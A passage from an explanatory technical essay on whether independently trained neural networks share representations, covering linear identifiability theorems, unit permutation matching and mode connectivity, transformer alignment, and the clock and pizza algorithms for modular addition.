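If two models assign equal probabilities everywhere, the right-hand sides must also be equal. Each pair of outputs gives one linear equation connecting the two representations of x. With M units in the last layer, M independent equations are enough to solve for one representation in terms of the other, and the solution is the same matrix for every x. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves this theorem. Identifiability means that the outputs determine the representation up to a stated class of transformations, in this case invertible linear maps.

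For example, suppose the last layer has two units and there are three tokens. One model has output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the first model represents an input as (2, 1), the tokens' scores are 2, 1 and 0. To produce the same scores, the second model must represent that input as (1, 1). In general, if the first model represents an input as (a, b), the second must represent it as (a − b, b).

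The theorem's diversity condition requires the differences between output vectors to span all M dimensions of the representation, which takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have enough. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 units in its last layer. An image classifier with ten labels and 512 units in its last layer has too few. Its outputs depend on at most nine directions, so the representation can vary freely in the other 503 without changing the outputs.

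If a weighted sum of one model's activations reveals whether a sentence is in French, some weighted sum of the other model's linearly related activations reveals it equally well. But a linear map can change distances, angles and nearest neighbours, as the matrix A did. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have CKA and neighbour scores well below 1, even at the last layer.

The argument does not apply to earlier layers, because the path from them to the output is nonlinear and the equations above no longer hold. Swapping or rescaling hidden units changes those layers without affecting any output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As the theorem suggests, they found that the models' last layers were much closer to linear maps of one another than three earlier layers were.

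They also varied the size of a small image model, increasing the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192 while keeping the final representation at 64 dimensions. Pairs of larger models had representations that were closer to being linear maps of each other. Because the representations always had the same dimension, this trend cannot come from the chance overlap that inflates scores in wider layers.

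A newer theorem does cover earlier layers, at the price of a strong assumption. Suppose two networks have equal outputs, and the layers after some point preserve distances exactly. The distances between inputs at that point must then equal the distances between outputs, so they are the same in both networks, and the representations differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend this to later layers that change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The mismatch is then at most a constant times

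√(2L + L²).

This is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 1.7 for L = 1. The bound suits autoencoders better than classifiers, because a classifier's later layers map many different images to nearly the same output and so shrink distances greatly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, although several common training methods push networks towards meeting it.

They also measured how well the representations of real models line up. For two 160-million-parameter Pythia models with different seeds, the average error, as a fraction of the representation space's diameter, was 0.219 under the best one-to-one matching of units, 0.150 under the best rotation, and 0.131 under the best linear map. Even the linear map left some error, as expected for models whose outputs are only roughly equal.

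### Nearly equal outputs

Real training runs never agree exactly, so the theorem is useful only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models' outputs can be small without their representations being nearly equivalent.

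The difficulty comes from unlikely outputs. Suppose one model gives three labels probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.99, 0.001 and 0.009. The KL divergence between them is 0.018 nats. If both models become more confident and the probabilities of the two less likely labels fall to a tenth of what they were, the divergence falls to 0.0018. But the log ratio of the second label's probability to the third's is still 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other, and these log ratios determine the last layer.

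Nielsen and colleagues build pairs of models that favour the same label for each input but arrange the labels differently in their representations. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' output distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the average canonical correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001.

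Two models can therefore get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss and still have unrelated last layers, at least when each input has only one correct label. Natural text is less extreme, because several next words are often plausible and a small KL divergence fixes the log ratios between their probabilities. But five plausible tokens give only four ratios, and the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers. The rest of the layer depends on how the model ranks tokens that almost never occur in that context.

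Trained networks can also have nearly equal losses but different internal representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two units in the last layer, which makes the arrangement of classes easy to plot. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 nats, so they are not an example of models with nearly equal outputs.

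Nielsen and colleagues then define a distance between models for which closeness does imply similar representations. It compares log-probabilities instead of probabilities, so disagreements about unlikely labels count in full. For each label, it measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs. It makes a similar comparison across labels for each input, then takes the largest value. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the layer and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 0.25 for two units, or below about 0.00065 for 768 units. None of the CIFAR-10 models were close enough for the bound to apply.

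Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from 20 random seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256, to classify points in the plane by their angle. As width increased, this distance between pairs of networks fell on average and varied less, and their representations became more alike. This result directly supports the capacity hypothesis, but the networks were very small and the task was artificial. Nielsen and colleagues also excluded runs with accuracy of 90% or less, most of which used narrow networks, so the trend might be even stronger across all runs.

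### Matching the units of two networks

Comparing weights directly is harder because the order of the units is arbitrary. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, and the image classifier ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured in 2021 that these orderings are the main reason why separate runs look so different. They proposed that if the networks are wide enough, one can reorder the units of most trained networks so that the loss stays low along the straight line between any two of them. Once reordered, these networks would all lie in one low-loss region. The test is the loss barrier, or how far the loss rises along that line.

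The researchers proved the conjecture only for untrained networks with one hidden layer. For trained networks, they could not search all the orderings, so they compared the barriers between separate runs with those between randomly reordered copies of a single run. The barriers were similar across more than 3,000 networks. This fits the conjecture, but the researchers did not find the reorderings that would confirm it.

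Ainsworth and colleagues found practical ways to search for a good reordering of units. One method pairs units whose activations are similar across the training data. Another uses only the weights and tries to order the units so that the two networks' weights are as close as possible. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time, which takes seconds to minutes.

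Matching worked much better on wider networks. For ResNet-20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, it left a barrier between networks of standard width but none between much wider ones. On ImageNet, it removed 67% of the barrier between two standard ResNet-50s. Infinite-width theory gives a reason to expect width to help, because the units of very wide μP networks come from one distribution, so each unit should have a close counterpart in another run. However, *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much larger loss of performance from the same method.

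Some solutions cannot be connected in this way. A linear network with one hidden unit and weights 10 and 0.1 multiplies its input by 1, and so does one with weights 0.1 and 10. Their average has two weights of 5.05 and multiplies its input by about 25.5. Reordering cannot help because there is only one unit, and replacing 10 with a larger number can make the error as large as desired. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that barriers can be unbounded in deeper networks too, even after reordering the units of the first two layers. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed networks that no reordering can connect. The conjecture concerns only solutions that ordinary training finds, so these cases do not refute it.

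### What a low barrier means

A low barrier between two networks may not mean that they contain the same units in a different order. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of very wide networks without matching any units, and the averaged networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. Randomly reordering the units before averaging made little difference.

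| Network and data | Width, relative to standard | Accuracy lost without matching (points) | Accuracy lost with matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 | 5.1 |

These figures are averages over three merges and vary widely, so they do not establish that matching does harm, but they make it hard to argue that matching is necessary at these widths. Entezari and colleagues earlier found high barriers between unmatched ResNets at every width they tested, but their widest network had only 256 channels.

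Ito and colleagues explain the result by showing that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble. Write z₁ and z₂ for the two networks' activations in one layer, and W₁ and W₂ for their weights in the next. If the averaged network's activations are (z₁ + z₂)/2, its next layer computes

(W₁ + W₂)/2 × (z₁ + z₂)/2 = (W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + W₁z₂ + W₂z₁)/4.

The last two terms mix the networks. If each network's weights map the other's activations to nearly zero, these terms nearly vanish and one set of weights carries out both computations side by side. Each layer halves the size of the activations, so the final scores are much too small. Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the scores by a constant when they measured the loss. The mixed terms nearly vanish only if the weights respond to few directions, and the effect disappeared with weaker weight decay.

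An ensemble that averages scores never has a higher log loss than its members have on average, by the identity for pooled predictions. If a merged network acts as such an ensemble, the loss barrier between the two original networks can be zero even when they share no features and make different errors. Low barriers between very wide networks are therefore weak evidence that the networks have the same internal structure.

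Matched networks need not compute the same function. On MNIST, Ainsworth and colleagues found a lower test loss partway along the line between two matched networks' weights than at either end. If matching had made the weights identical, the loss would have been constant along that line.

### Transformers

Reordering units is often not enough for transformers, because other changes to their weights also preserve the function. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another by multiplying two sets of weights, called queries and keys. Only their product matters, so multiplying one set by an invertible matrix preserves the function if the other set is multiplied by the inverse, as in the linear network. Reordering the heads also preserves it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses another such change, which rotates the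 running total to which each layer adds its output and rotates the surrounding weights to match.

With these extra changes, Theus and colleagues found paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers, and between independently trained GPT-2 models. One of their methods tunes the alignment directly to lower the loss between the two models. They also found that matching one unit to a blend of several can improve the results further, although this no longer preserves the function exactly. Such a path is evidence that the two models are compatible after considerable adjustment, which is a weaker claim than that their units correspond.

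The outputs of such a model don't determine what the 100th number in its running total stands for, because a rotated copy with different numbers gives the same predictions.

### Different procedures for modular addition

Networks can also differ in the procedure they use. The best-studied example is modular addition, where the network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p, like adding hours on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas (2023) examined small networks that learned this task almost perfectly and found two main procedures.

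Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The number a gets the angle α = 2πka/p, where the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the sequence winds around. Let β and γ be the angles of b and of a possible answer c. The "clock" procedure multiplies coordinates to add the angles, using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

It then gives each answer a score of cos(α + β − γ), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

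The "pizza" procedure averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, and its distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|. The score becomes

|cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(α + β − γ).

The correct answer still scores highest, but the scores are weak when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. With p = 59 and k = 1, the first factor is only 0.03 for two numbers that differ by 29. At k = 2, the factor is almost 1 for the same pair, so a network that combines several frequencies can produce strong scores for pairs that score weakly at one frequency.

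Zhong and colleagues found the clock algorithm in transformers with ordinary attention and the pizza algorithm in transformers with attention fixed to be uniform. Some networks ran both in parallel. Small changes in settings or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned.

The clock and pizza procedures produce the same labels but different scores, because only the pizza's confidence depends on the difference between the inputs a and b. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to help tell the two apart. Perfect networks of the two kinds would never disagree on a label, but comparing their output probabilities could distinguish them without examining their internals.

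Whether these count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and 5 together determine any whole number below 15. Similarly, each frequency in the networks narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency. On this account, the networks share an overall plan but differ in how they carry out one step.

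Even two networks that both add modulo p using the clock algorithm can use different frequencies. If p is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero k modulo p rearranges the numbers around the circle but preserves addition, because ka + kb = k(a + b). The task therefore doesn't favor any one frequency, and the choice depends on chance differences in training.

### Carrying findings from one run to another

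Of the interpretability findings about how one trained model works, claims about particular units carry over least well to another run. A unit's position in its layer has no significance there, and matching units across runs may find no close counterpart. Methods that look for natural axes in the activations help somewhat. Nelson and colleagues applied one of these, independent component analysis, to the two Pythia models, and it closed a quarter of the gap between matching units one to one and using the best rotation.

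Information that a linear probe can read from the last layer is a better candidate for something two training runs share. If the models' outputs are close enough, including on unlikely tokens, the same information should be available in both. A researcher would still have to fit a new probe, or use shared inputs to fit a linear map between the two models. But a good fit doesn't establish that the models compute the same function. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, how well one representation predicted another depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had reached, and much less on whether their functions matched.

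Finding information in a model's activations with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one language model's activations whether its answer was correct, then applied them to other models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test.

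The same study found that models with similar activations can still give different answers. Average CKA between models was 0.951 on questions they answered differently and 0.906 on those they answered alike. It was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict correctness and 0.274 in the layers after. The scores are uncalibrated, but chance overlap is unlikely to explain so large a drop within the same models.

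A claim about how a network computes its output therefore needs a causal test in each training run, such as removing or altering the relevant activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For modular addition, a researcher could expect a new network to use several circles, but would have to measure which frequencies it uses and whether it multiplies or averages.
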